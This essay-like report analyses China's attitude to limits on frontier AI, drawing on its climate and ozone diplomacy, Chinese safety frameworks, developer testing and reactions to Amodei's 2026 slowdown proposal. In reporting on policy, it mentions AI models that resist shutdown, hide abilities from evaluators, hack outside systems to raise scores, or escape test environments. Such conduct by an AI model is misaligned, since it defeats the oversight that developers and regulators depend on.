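The target of Chinese complaints changed. In 1997 China objected to limits on emissions. In Antalya, Chinese experts complained about American tariffs and the European Union's carbon charge on imports. Chen Hong of East China Normal University told the Global Times that Western countries call for urgent climate action while they "erect trade barriers" against Chinese electric cars and solar products. In the terms used for AI, China had largely stopped treating the mutual limit as a brake and was attacking something closer to a denial measure, since tariffs keep Chinese companies out of foreign markets much as chip controls keep them from foreign technology. If AI went the same way, Chinese officials would still use the word *èzhì* for chip controls but would use it less for a cap.

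### Why did the commitments change?

Air pollution fits the timing of the 2014 announcement well. Smog in Beijing reached dangerous levels in January 2013, and Premier Li Keqiang declared war on pollution in March 2014, eight months before Xi made the announcement with Obama. Burning less coal reduces both smog and carbon dioxide. But China's climate pledges became stronger between 2013 and 2020, even as the average level of fine particles in Beijing's air fell by more than half. Power stations can also filter their smoke without emitting less carbon dioxide, so pollution explains why China acted in 2014 better than why it kept strengthening its pledges.

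John Kerry, the former US secretary of state, gives energy security as the reason, telling The Guardian that China realised it depended far too much on foreign oil and gas. This dependence is a strong reason to adopt electric cars but a much weaker one to cut emissions, because China has plenty of coal. After power shortages in the autumn of 2021, Beijing approved a wave of new coal-fired power stations. China's desire for secure energy can therefore raise emissions as well as lower them.

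The industrial explanation has stronger statistical support. China has about 85 percent of the world's production capacity in the solar supply chain and 80 percent in lithium-ion batteries, The Guardian reports. Its factories built nearly 75 percent of all electric cars in 2025, and its clean-technology exports passed $220 billion that year. Other countries' climate targets now create customers for Chinese companies. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Not so fast* points out that Beijing planned its push into these industries before the Paris Agreement and before it announced the 2060 goal. This order suggests that China built the industries mainly for economic reasons and found climate limits easier to accept afterwards. By March 2026, The Wire China's *China's Climate Focus is Shifting from Carbon Cuts to Green Tech Dominance* was predicting that China's climate diplomacy would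 become more like trade diplomacy.

Foreign pressure probably mattered most between 2009 and 2014. After the criticism at Copenhagen, Chinese leaders increasingly looked for common ground with other governments, according to the Oxford Institute. But pressure can't explain the 2020 pledge, which Xi made when Donald Trump was taking the United States out of the Paris Agreement and asking nothing of China. Beijing also dislikes appearing to give in. Its 2021 submission to the UN said it was acting "not at others' request but on China's own initiative". Asia Society's *Will China Assume Greater Climate Leadership in Light of U.S. Retreat?* finds that Beijing resents periodic "lectures" from the West and sees its own gradual approach as more credible.

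The form of the Paris Agreement made all of this easier. Negotiators at Kyoto had set binding targets for rich countries from above. In the years before Paris, they moved to what Dialogue Earth called a bottom-up model, in which each country chooses its own contribution and nobody punishes a country that misses its target. China could therefore accept a target without conceding that anyone had the right to impose one. The agreement's form is the best explanation for why China took part, because nearly every government in the world submitted a target on those terms, including many with no prospect of becoming great powers. I would look to industry to explain why China's targets became tougher after the United States left.

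Only some of these causes depend on rising power. Industrial advantage clearly does, because China had to become the leading producer before it could profit from other countries' limits. Foreign pressure does in part, because other governments pressed China hardest once no agreement could work without it. Smog and oil imports came from economic growth, and neither required China to match any other country's power. Letting each country choose its own limits suited weak states as well as strong ones.

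Rising power also gave China a reason to keep its developing-country status. *Three reasons why China wants global green leadership after Cop30* argues that the closer China comes to America's traditional role, the more other countries will expect it to accept historical responsibility for climate change. China's total emissions since 1850 already exceed those of the European Union's 27 members. Giving up developing-country status would therefore be worse for Beijing now than in 1997.

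### India and Brazil

India's record suggests that growth alone doesn't determine a country's position. Its share of world carbon dioxide emissions rose from about 3 percent in 1992 to about 8 percent in 2024. In 1991 two Indian environmentalists, Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, described blaming developing countries for global warming as "environmental colonialism," in a passage that the Indonesian researcher Sari quotes. At COP31 India's environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, still called it "unjustified" to expect the Global South to bear the burden of historical emissions, according to Business Standard's *COP31* (2026). India has nonetheless pledged to cut its carbon intensity and to reach net zero emissions by 2070. Like China, it has accepted numerical targets while still claiming developing-country status, but it lacks China's dominance in clean technology and hasn't promised an absolute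 cut in emissions. The comparison is imperfect because India is also much poorer and emits far less per person.

Brazil moved further and sooner than either of them. In 1997 its foreign minister refused any limit that would interfere with economic development. In 2015 Brazil promised to cut its total emissions to 37 percent below 2005 levels by 2025. China didn't offer an absolute cut until 2025. Brazil's economy was shrinking when it made its promise, and much of its emissions came from clearing forests, which it could reduce without closing factories. The cost of a limit therefore seems to have mattered more than the country's rank.

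### How China joined the Montreal Protocol

China joined the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the agreement to protect the ozone layer, while it was still poor. The protocol required governments to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and foams that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, but China stayed out at first. Its households were just starting to buy refrigerators, and foreign companies owned the technology for making substitutes.

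In 1989 Chinese delegates called for an international fund to help developing countries switch away from CFCs. The members created one in London in June 1990, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. They also agreed that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on receiving the money and technology. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later. The fund later agreed to pay China $150 million to stop producing CFCs, and China ended nearly all production in 2007, more than two years ahead of schedule.

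When China joined the Montreal Protocol, it was far behind the West in chemicals and in everything else relevant to the treaty. It joined because other countries covered much of the cost and helped it obtain substitutes for CFCs. It also faced restrictions on trading CFCs with members if it stayed out. The payments didn't guarantee compliance. Scientists later used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace a surge in emissions of CFC-11, which was banned, to eastern China. The emissions fell again after the discovery became public.

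The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues contains both of these inducements, because members would share in decisions about chips and outsiders could face export controls. But advanced chips would be harder for Washington to hand over than substitutes for CFCs, which are used for refrigeration and have little military value. The chips can train the models that the treaty is meant to prevent, and American officials regard selling them to China as dangerous in itself. Washington might more easily offer China computing power in monitored data centres outside the country, which it could cut off if China cheated. The November 2026 rental rule moved American policy away from such an offer.

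### Would a limit on AI help Chinese industry?

A country that burns less coal and oil has to buy replacements, and Chinese companies make most of them. A cap on frontier AI training would stop companies from making a product without creating a market for a substitute, and the Chinese developers closest to the frontier would lose the most.

The effect of a cap would depend on its level. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would have prevented xAI from training Grok 4 but allowed Moonshot to train Kimi K2 Thinking. Chinese developers have had to learn to do more with less computing power, so a ceiling in that range would give them an advantage. Washington would be very unlikely to accept it for that reason. Under Scher and colleagues' much lower ceiling, neither company could have trained its model.

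Some narrower rules would be less one-sided but could still favour Chinese companies. If governments required that outside experts could examine the weights of any model used in courts, hospitals or ministries, developers of open-weight models would already qualify, and most of the leading ones are Chinese. Common safety tests could also help if other countries recognised results from Chinese laboratories, as Beijing proposed in 2025, because a Chinese company could then pass one test and sell in many markets. The effect of energy standards is harder to judge, because Chinese developers train models efficiently but Huawei's chips appear to do less work than Nvidia's for the same electricity. All these rules would manage risk, and none would slow frontier development much. A rule against releasing dangerous weights would do more for safety, but it would hurt Chinese companies most.

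Governments could also follow the Paris Agreement and let each country declare its own ceiling on AI training. Beijing could present its ceiling as China's own initiative and would have no foreign demand to resist. Judging by its climate pledges, it would probably choose a level its developers didn't expect to reach. Some of this is tolerable in climate policy, because every tonne a country avoids emitting helps a little and a missed target does limited harm. But a single AI model above the safe level could do serious damage, so a generous ceiling might protect nobody.

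Burning more coal than a rival does not give a country a decisive military lead, so China could cut emissions without worrying that the United States would use the time to build something that left China defenceless. Both countries would have that worry if they limited AI. China also took sixteen years to move from its first emissions-intensity target to its first absolute one, which is longer than most people who want to limit frontier AI think they have.

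## Does Beijing want limits on its own AI developers?

Smog gave China's leaders a reason to burn less coal, regardless of what foreign governments asked. Their own fear of Chinese AI could likewise give them a reason to limit it. Since 2025, Chinese officials have spoken more often and more specifically about losing control of AI. But no Chinese rule limits how large a model a company may train, or how fast, and the tests that developers must pass before a release are mostly about politics and social order.

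### What the leadership has said

At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against unrestrained global competition in AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore. He compared AI without safety to driving on a highway without brakes.

On 25 April the Politburo, the Communist Party's two dozen or so top leaders, held a study session on AI. Xi told them that the technology brought "unprecedented risks" as well as opportunities. He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, but he spent more of the session on self-reliance in chips and software and on putting AI to use. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist, briefed the Politburo at the session. Three months later he warned a Shanghai conference that people could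 lose control of AI that improves itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. It is not publicly known whether he gave the Politburo the same warning.

Xi himself raised loss of control at another study session in January 2026, though he was talking about future technologies in general. His first known mention of it as an AI risk was in his Shanghai speech that July, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments. She says he may not mean the same thing by it as AI safety researchers do. "Controllable" has been a standard word in Chinese AI policy for years, and it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

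Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in the same collection that a smaller gap did change Beijing's attitude. When Chinese models lagged, she writes, decision makers treated the safety of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most AI products, as a distant problem. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, officials talk about it more seriously. The timing fits her argument, but Anthropic had also announced Mythos, a model capable of hacking, that April, which would have worried Beijing even if Chinese companies had been years behind. Lu leaves open whether officials will act on what they now say.

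The security agencies worry about both Chinese and foreign AI. Beijing has added AI to its national emergency response plan, alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to Mint's *China is worried AI threatens party rule*, a Wall Street Journal article. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported that on 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, called for vigilance over frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. That month, the state security minister wrote about the danger American models pose to Chinese infrastructure. Limits on Chinese developers alone would not reduce that danger, so it is a better argument for a mutual limit than for a domestic one.

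The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 follows recommendations that the Party issued in October 2025. The Party wants AI throughout the economy and, in the same passage, asks for better laws, standards and ethical rules to govern it. It also lists AI among new fields, such as biology and space, in which China must strengthen its national security. The recommendations set no ceiling on AI development.

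### The safety frameworks

Officials and experts describe the dangers in much more detail in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260, a national standards committee, has issued every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes Version 2.0, issued in September 2025, as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, including the risk that criminals could more easily train malicious models. In the same version, TC260 warned that terrorists might learn from AI how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and that people might lose control of advanced systems. It recommended leaving dangerous material out of training data, and building in circuit breakers and "one-click" controls for extreme situations.

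None of this is binding, but Sheehan and Singer think TC260 wrote the framework mainly for Chinese regulators and companies. That would make it better evidence of real concern than a text written for diplomats. TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, and ten days later it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks. The grade would depend on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that the aim had grown from preventing risks to keeping AI under human control.

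Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released"). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that refuse to shut down, hide their abilities from evaluators and break into outside systems to improve a test score. It also describes AI beginning to speed up its own improvement, and raises the question of whether "the speed and direction" of progress will exceed what people can foresee and control. Amodei's essay, published two days earlier, gave a similar reason for slowing down.

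TC260 stops well short of his conclusion. It calls innovation the "first priority" of AI governance and promises regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try new products with some tolerance for mistakes. Its list of safety risks inherent in AI also includes certain countries' use of export controls to create barriers to development and "maliciously" cut the global supply chain. The containment framing now appears in the same official list as models that deceive their evaluators. A Chinese negotiator could therefore cite a domestic text when presenting an end to chip controls as a safety measure.

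### What developers must do before a release

Beijing's main rules for chatbots and similar products date from 2023. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent their models from producing anything that incites subversion, damages the national image or undermines unity, as Wang explains. Companies must test and register such a model before offering it to the Chinese public.

Under requirements that took effect in November 2025, developers must check that at least 96 percent of their training material is safe, and a chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of test questions meant to draw out forbidden answers. 24.KG's *Китай ужесточил регулирование искусственного интеллекта* ("China has tightened regulation of artificial intelligence"), a Kyrgyz summary of the Journal's reporting, gives these thresholds and lists subversion, violence, discrimination and the illegal use of people's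 images as unsafe content. Alibaba and DeepSeek helped draft the requirements.

A test of this kind checks whether a chatbot will talk about the Tiananmen Square killings, not whether it can break into a power company's network. The two concerns overlap a little, since a model that refuses to discuss violence may also refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Outside researchers told the Journal that Chinese chatbots produce less violence and pornography by some measures, and are less likely to steer people towards self-harm. But Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said recent tests found them easier than American chatbots to jailbreak in English.

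| Measure | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Binding | Political and social content; registration before public release |
| Content requirements, November 2025 | Developers must meet them before release | 96% safe training data; 95% refusals |
| AI agent policy, May 2026 | Official policy, with general duties | Detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents |
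| AI companion rules, July 2026 | Binding | Emotional dependence, children |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Guidance | Nearly every risk, including loss of control |
| National standard for agent safety | In drafting | Mandatory once adopted |

None of these measures limits computing power or the pace of training. The 2023 rules do not apply to a model that a company develops without offering it to the public in China, so a company could train a very dangerous model and use it internally without reaching the stage at which officials ask for tests. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports a similar finding by SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, that Beijing's binding rules mainly govern applications and impose no duties linked to a model's capabilities.

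Guidance can matter before it becomes law. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, told Chinese state television that regulators can judge companies against the framework, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("News 1+1: AI safety governance, upgraded again!"). The planned standard for agents, the systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, would go further by being mandatory for developers. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, says it would be the first of its kind in the world. But officials have also retreated from strict drafts. An early version of the companion rules required a person to take over the conversation if a user seemed suicidal. The final requirement is less demanding, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

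### Who argues for frontier safety?

Chinese scientists began raising these dangers in the late 2010s. In 2023 Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July 2025 Chinese and foreign scientists signed the "Shanghai Consensus", which called for red lines (things AI must never do) and for research on systems that are safe by design.

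The best-connected advocates work through the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) lists among the association's leading figures Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. The association is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry. It represents China abroad and advises the government but, unlike its counterparts, does not test models itself. Its leaders say they have the government's support, a claim Singer and colleagues find credible.

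The Shanghai AI Laboratory has a more direct way to affect Chinese rules. In 2026 TC260 created a working group on AI safety and made the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, its chair. One of the vice-chairs comes from a research institute of the police ministry, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. At the group's first meeting Zhou asked it to anticipate frontier risks. As chair, he can put his concerns into standards that companies may later have to meet, but he has to work with officials whose idea of safety is likely to be broader than his.

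The order of events is the best evidence that these people have influence. Scientists warned about loss of control first, TC260 put it in a framework under the regulator's guidance, and Xi then used the term in a major speech. Legal scholars also have a precedent in an expert draft on personal data, which preceded a law that China adopted in 2021 and resembled it in some respects. ChinaFile describes three later academic drafts of a general AI law, one of which would make developers liable if they failed to test a model adequately.

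But a warning that comes before a policy did not necessarily cause it. In May 2026, a guest on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* attributed the change in Beijing largely to the technology, and only partly to the groups that had promoted the issue. He said China's leaders had raised AI safety for discussion but "haven't made up their mind". Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backed the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions.

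The strongest evidence against their influence is that, after three frameworks, no developer has a legal duty to test for dangerous capabilities before training or releasing a model. Even within the state system, experts disagree about the danger. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI might escape control but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely to happen soon. I think the advocates have changed what officials talk about and what the standards committee works on, but not yet what companies must do.

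### What companies test and publish

Seventeen Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance. SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found results tied to the specific model for only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, and only nine of those models had such results by the day of release.

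Under the fairly strict definition, a company had to publish a number or a substantive finding on something like harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks or dangerous capabilities. A general claim to have trained a model safely did not count. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) ("A disclosure gap in AI safety tests in China") explains that the researchers also counted sizes and versions separately and did not apply a flagship's result to its variants. A company that tested its flagship and then released ten smaller versions untested would score one in eleven, or 9 percent. The low total therefore exaggerates how often companies neglect their most powerful models, and it leaves out private tests. DeepSeek, for example, says it evaluates its models for safety and attacks them to find weaknesses.

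SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, so the 3.6 percent can't show how much worse Chinese practice is. More telling, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for all three main dangers (hacking, biological weapons and loss of control). Leading American companies have published detailed safety reports for some of their major models.

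Outsiders fill part of the gap. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, invited companies to register their models for safety evaluations in June and July 2026, with certificates and published results to follow, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). Because registration was by invitation, the results may favour companies that expect to do well. Concordia AI runs its own monitoring platform. Headlines in its *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, and in August that Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold. Import AI reported that Chinese researchers tested about 20 Chinese and Western models in 2025 and found that reasoning models were generally more capable and less safe.

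Some of the technical evidence of AI's dangers comes from within China, so Beijing does not have to take an American company's word for them. That makes the concern easier to accept in a country where many people suspect that American warnings are a trap.

### The pressure to build and deploy

The State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Officials hope AI will help the country cope with falling prices and an ageing population. A regulator who delays a model may therefore delay something the rest of the government is relying on. The Journal's sources said Chinese authorities fear that too much regulation would leave the country in the second tier, behind the United States.

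Local governments add to the pressure because they compete to attract AI companies. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of vouchers for computing power in July 2025. That month, Xi asked whether every province really needed to invest in AI, computing power and electric vehicles. He was worried about waste and duplication, which shows that Beijing sometimes wants less AI investment for reasons unrelated to safety.

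Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China points out that frontier models are becoming more expensive to train, which makes selling access to closed models more tempting. A dangerous model would be easier to withdraw if it were closed. But a company that paused for months of extra tests would give its domestic rivals time to take its customers, and no rule obliges those rivals to pause too.

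Beijing restrains business when it sees a threat to stability. A court in Hangzhou ruled that a company had illegally dismissed a worker whose job AI could mostly do, and an arbitration panel in Beijing ruled for the employee in a similar case. Both decisions make it more expensive to replace workers with AI, but neither restricts what developers build.

### Has Beijing stopped a model?

Chinese officials are not known to have slowed or blocked any Chinese model in 2026 because of its dangerous capabilities. They might have done so privately, since neither a regulator nor a company would have much reason to announce it. The Business Times' sources blamed American measures for the delay to GLM-5.5 and the expected delay to Kimi K4.

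Beijing has held models back before, out of concern about political content. In 2023 companies waited three to six months to release models while regulators wrote the generative AI rules and worked through the first approvals, Sheehan says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Chinese developers were then much further behind American ones than they are now, and no foreign government had asked for a delay. A large gap therefore does not stop the Chinese government from slowing its own companies if it is frightened enough.

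In 2026, the closest thing to limits on Chinese AI developers came from the companies themselves. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it reviewed the model's hacking ability and warned organisations about flaws in their systems, then published the weights in August. It admitted that it could not control how people modified the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that by the end of November, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with weaker offensive hacking skills, and Alibaba had kept the weights of its newest Qwen model private. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said models would soon be able to do real harm in hacking and biology.

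Z.ai acted about two months before the commerce ministry proposed export controls on AI capable of attacking critical infrastructure. The other three acted after the proposal, so they were probably responding to the state as well as to the danger. The ministry's motives for the proposal were mixed too. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, thinks Beijing increasingly sees hacking ability as a strategic asset to keep at home. A government with that aim would want its developers to keep building such models but withhold them from foreigners.

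Sheehan thinks the existing system would let Beijing respond quickly if it came to fear AI-enabled cyberattacks as much as it fears dissent. Officials already receive test results before a public release and could add a hacking test. Beijing would still have to decide who was in charge, since the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the economic planners, the police, the state security ministry and the army all have a part in AI policy. It may have to decide soon, because the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, expects a Chinese model with the hacking ability of Mythos by February 2027.

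## How did China respond to proposals for restraint in 2026?

In 2026 the Chinese government agreed to talk with Washington about AI risks and objected to American efforts to deny China chips and models. It neither offered nor accepted a limit on AI development. When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Chinese officials criticised hostility towards their country, while a party newspaper and the experts it quoted attacked the proposal itself.

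In 2026, nobody who could deliver a slowdown offered China one without denial measures attached. China's response that year is therefore good evidence of how it reacts to a slowdown combined with denial measures, but much weaker evidence of how it would react to a mutual limit alone.

### Before the essay

The Chinese and American governments began discussing AI risks when Chinese models were much further behind. Their officials first met about these risks in Geneva in May 2024, where the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made that pledge, and an American official had publicly asked China and Russia to do the same.

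China accepted a rule that Washington had asked for and didn't call it containment. The rule applied equally to both countries and required neither to give anything up, since neither was known to want a computer making that decision. It belongs with risk talks on the four-step scale because it concerns human control and doesn't limit the pace of development. China reached that step two months before DeepSeek released R1, so it can't have needed near-parity to take it.

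Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a dialogue on AI between their governments. The same month, Anthropic published a paper arguing for an American lead of 12 to 24 months, and Chinese state media attacked the company over chip controls. In *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests*, published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, Tang and Hu (2026) replied that the company was protecting its own profits and that true technology companies "despise" the suppression of foreign competitors.

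On 30 August a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV set a condition for "substantive" discussions in the talks. It said Washington must first prove that its own AI companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), a Bloomberg story. Officials from the two countries met three weeks later, although Congress had passed no such rules. Either Beijing dropped the condition or the account had never spoken for the negotiators.

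Still, the condition asks for equal duties, and a government that insists on the same audits for both countries' companies has accepted, at least in principle, that someone should audit them.

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei had become convinced that AI was improving faster than developers could make it safe. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents might use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet. He wrote that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

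He set out three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Some banks already have government supervisors working inside them. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
- Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
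- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as possible, and take the difficulty of verification seriously.

Besides the chip controls and the crackdown on distillation, he asked Washington to stop chip smuggling and to stop Chinese companies from remotely using data centres in other countries.

These denial measures are part of how the slowdown is supposed to work. Amodei promised that a coordinated strategy would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and slow down enough to lose six months. If Chinese developers keep their pace, the lead falls to two months. To keep it at eight, Washington must either persuade China to slow down too or set Chinese developers back six months, for example by denying them chips, and Amodei wanted to try both.

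A Chinese critic who rejects only the denial measures is therefore asking for an American slowdown that lets China catch up, which Amodei did not offer. A mutual limit would avoid this problem because both countries would slow down together. Amodei acknowledged that global pacing "will require cooperation with China", but he did not give Beijing terms or a timetable. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described the problem from Beijing's side, asking what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington wants it while restricting China's access to computing power.

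### What each speaker rejected

On 14 September, a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about the essay. His reply, about fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition, was milder than headlines such as "Beijing hits back". He didn't mention chip controls or reject a slowdown. He called for the "open and inclusive development" of AI. That sounds more like a wish to carry on than to slow down, but a spokesman could say that while his government negotiated a cap.

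The Global Times editorial was much harsher. It called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China", according to an Associated Press story in The Korea Times, *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). According to The Straits Times, the editorial claimed that Amodei's real aim was to hold back Chinese AI with technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies", and to shut China out of global AI governance. It warned that excluding China would raise the "risks of loss of control".

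In that warning, Global Times accepted Amodei's premise that people could lose control of AI and argued that this was a reason to include China. It objected to the denial measures and to a slowdown designed without Beijing.

The newspaper's report the next day quoted three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms expert, called the proposals "inappropriate," "hostile" and "groundless", according to Global Times. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes his point that Amodei wants restrictions on China now and its cooperation eventually. Xiang also called for communication and a consensus on safety among the leading AI powers, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026). Liu Shaoshan, the Shenzhen robotics researcher, argued that once people describe AI as decisive for national security, an AI company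 becomes "strategic infrastructure". That is a fair point about how the essay would sound in Beijing, since Amodei runs a private company but wrote about what the United States must do to stay ahead.

Three experts whom Qi interviewed for Global Times on 16 September objected most strongly to the slowdown itself. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua thought American companies wanted their rivals to slow down because the fast improvement of Chinese models had made them nervous. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade thought American companies needed an excuse because their huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, of a research academy under the Commerce Ministry, said Americans assume that other countries will do to them what they would do to others.

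Ma's argument has a gap, because China would catch up sooner if American companies slowed down and Chinese companies didn't. Ma avoids this by predicting that no American company will really slow down. In that case, talk of a slowdown can hurt China only if Chinese companies believe it and slow down themselves, or if Washington uses it to justify denial measures. The second danger is real, and it brings Ma's objection back to the chip controls.

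Zhou's remark also applies to his own side, because someone who assumes that Amodei must want to hold China back is inferring a rival's intentions from the history of the rivalry. Zhou ended by calling for coordination among the major economies.

**Chen Yixin**, China's minister of state security, published an essay on social media the same weekend. He wasn't replying to Amodei, although news reports covered the two together. Chen warned that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten China's "political, institutional, and ideological security". According to a fuller account in The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, he cited the abilities of models from Anthropic and OpenAI and said that certain countries and organisations could now find software flaws at scale and carry out complex hacking. He accused "certain nations" of using their AI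 advantage to hinder other countries' innovation. ABC News adds that he wanted China to speed up work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

Chen described a danger that an American slowdown would reduce, though he didn't discuss a slowdown. If American models can already threaten China's power grids and banks, stronger ones will give him more to worry about. He concluded instead that China should strengthen its defences. A minister responsible for counter-intelligence would naturally think of defence first, and he may see little point in asking Washington for restraint it has refused to show.

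Stan reports that China's Commerce Ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", and cites Global Times. This is probably a mistake. The ministry had accused Washington of technological hegemony on 9 September, three days before Amodei published the essay, in response to the American security agencies' charge of distillation. The Associated Press connects the ministry's remarks to that charge, as does ChinaTechNews's summary of the Global Times coverage.

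The ministry had taken the same position in July, when American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3. In the English text it published, a spokesperson opposed "politicizing and instrumentalising technology" and "stigmatizing Chinese companies". This was the Chinese government's first direct response to the accusation against Moonshot, according to the introduction to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The ministry's objections concern sanctions and access, so they are not evidence that it opposes a slowdown.

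Anthropic's May paper proposed denial measures and argued for an American lead, but it did not propose a slowdown. Amodei's September essay kept both and added a slowdown. Chinese state media responded to the two in much the same way, saying that Anthropic was using national security to protect its business from Chinese competitors. If the slowdown had caused the anger, the response in September should have differed more from the one in May. This suggests that the denial measures provoked most of the reaction. Only a proposal with a slowdown and no denial measures could confirm this, and no American leader made one in 2026.

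### A Chinese proposal about when to stop

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank with ties to Chen's ministry, went further than any of these speakers. He proposed that China and the United States agree on shared terms for AI risks, including terms for when developers should slow or halt training.

Shared terms are a modest idea, but the two governments would need them if they ever wanted a limit. They can't agree to stop at a dangerous level of capability unless they mean the same thing by "dangerous". The Chinese word *ānquán* covers both safety and security, so translation alone can create a disagreement. Shared terms could also be useful without a limit. If a Chinese official reported through an incident channel that a model had escaped its test environment, the American who received the report would need to know how serious that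 was on the Chinese scale.

Liu's proposal falls between the second and third steps. He treats a halt to training as something for the two countries to discuss, which neither Guo nor Chen did. But he doesn't name a threshold, and agreeing on what would justify a halt wouldn't oblige either country to halt. Liu is also a scholar, so the government can let him test an idea and disown it later. Beijing would move up the scale if it put his question on the agenda of the official dialogue.

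### The September summit

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit and focused on creating a channel for AI incidents. Trump then hosted Xi in Washington on 24 and 25 September. Late on the second night, the White House published its account of the outcome, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

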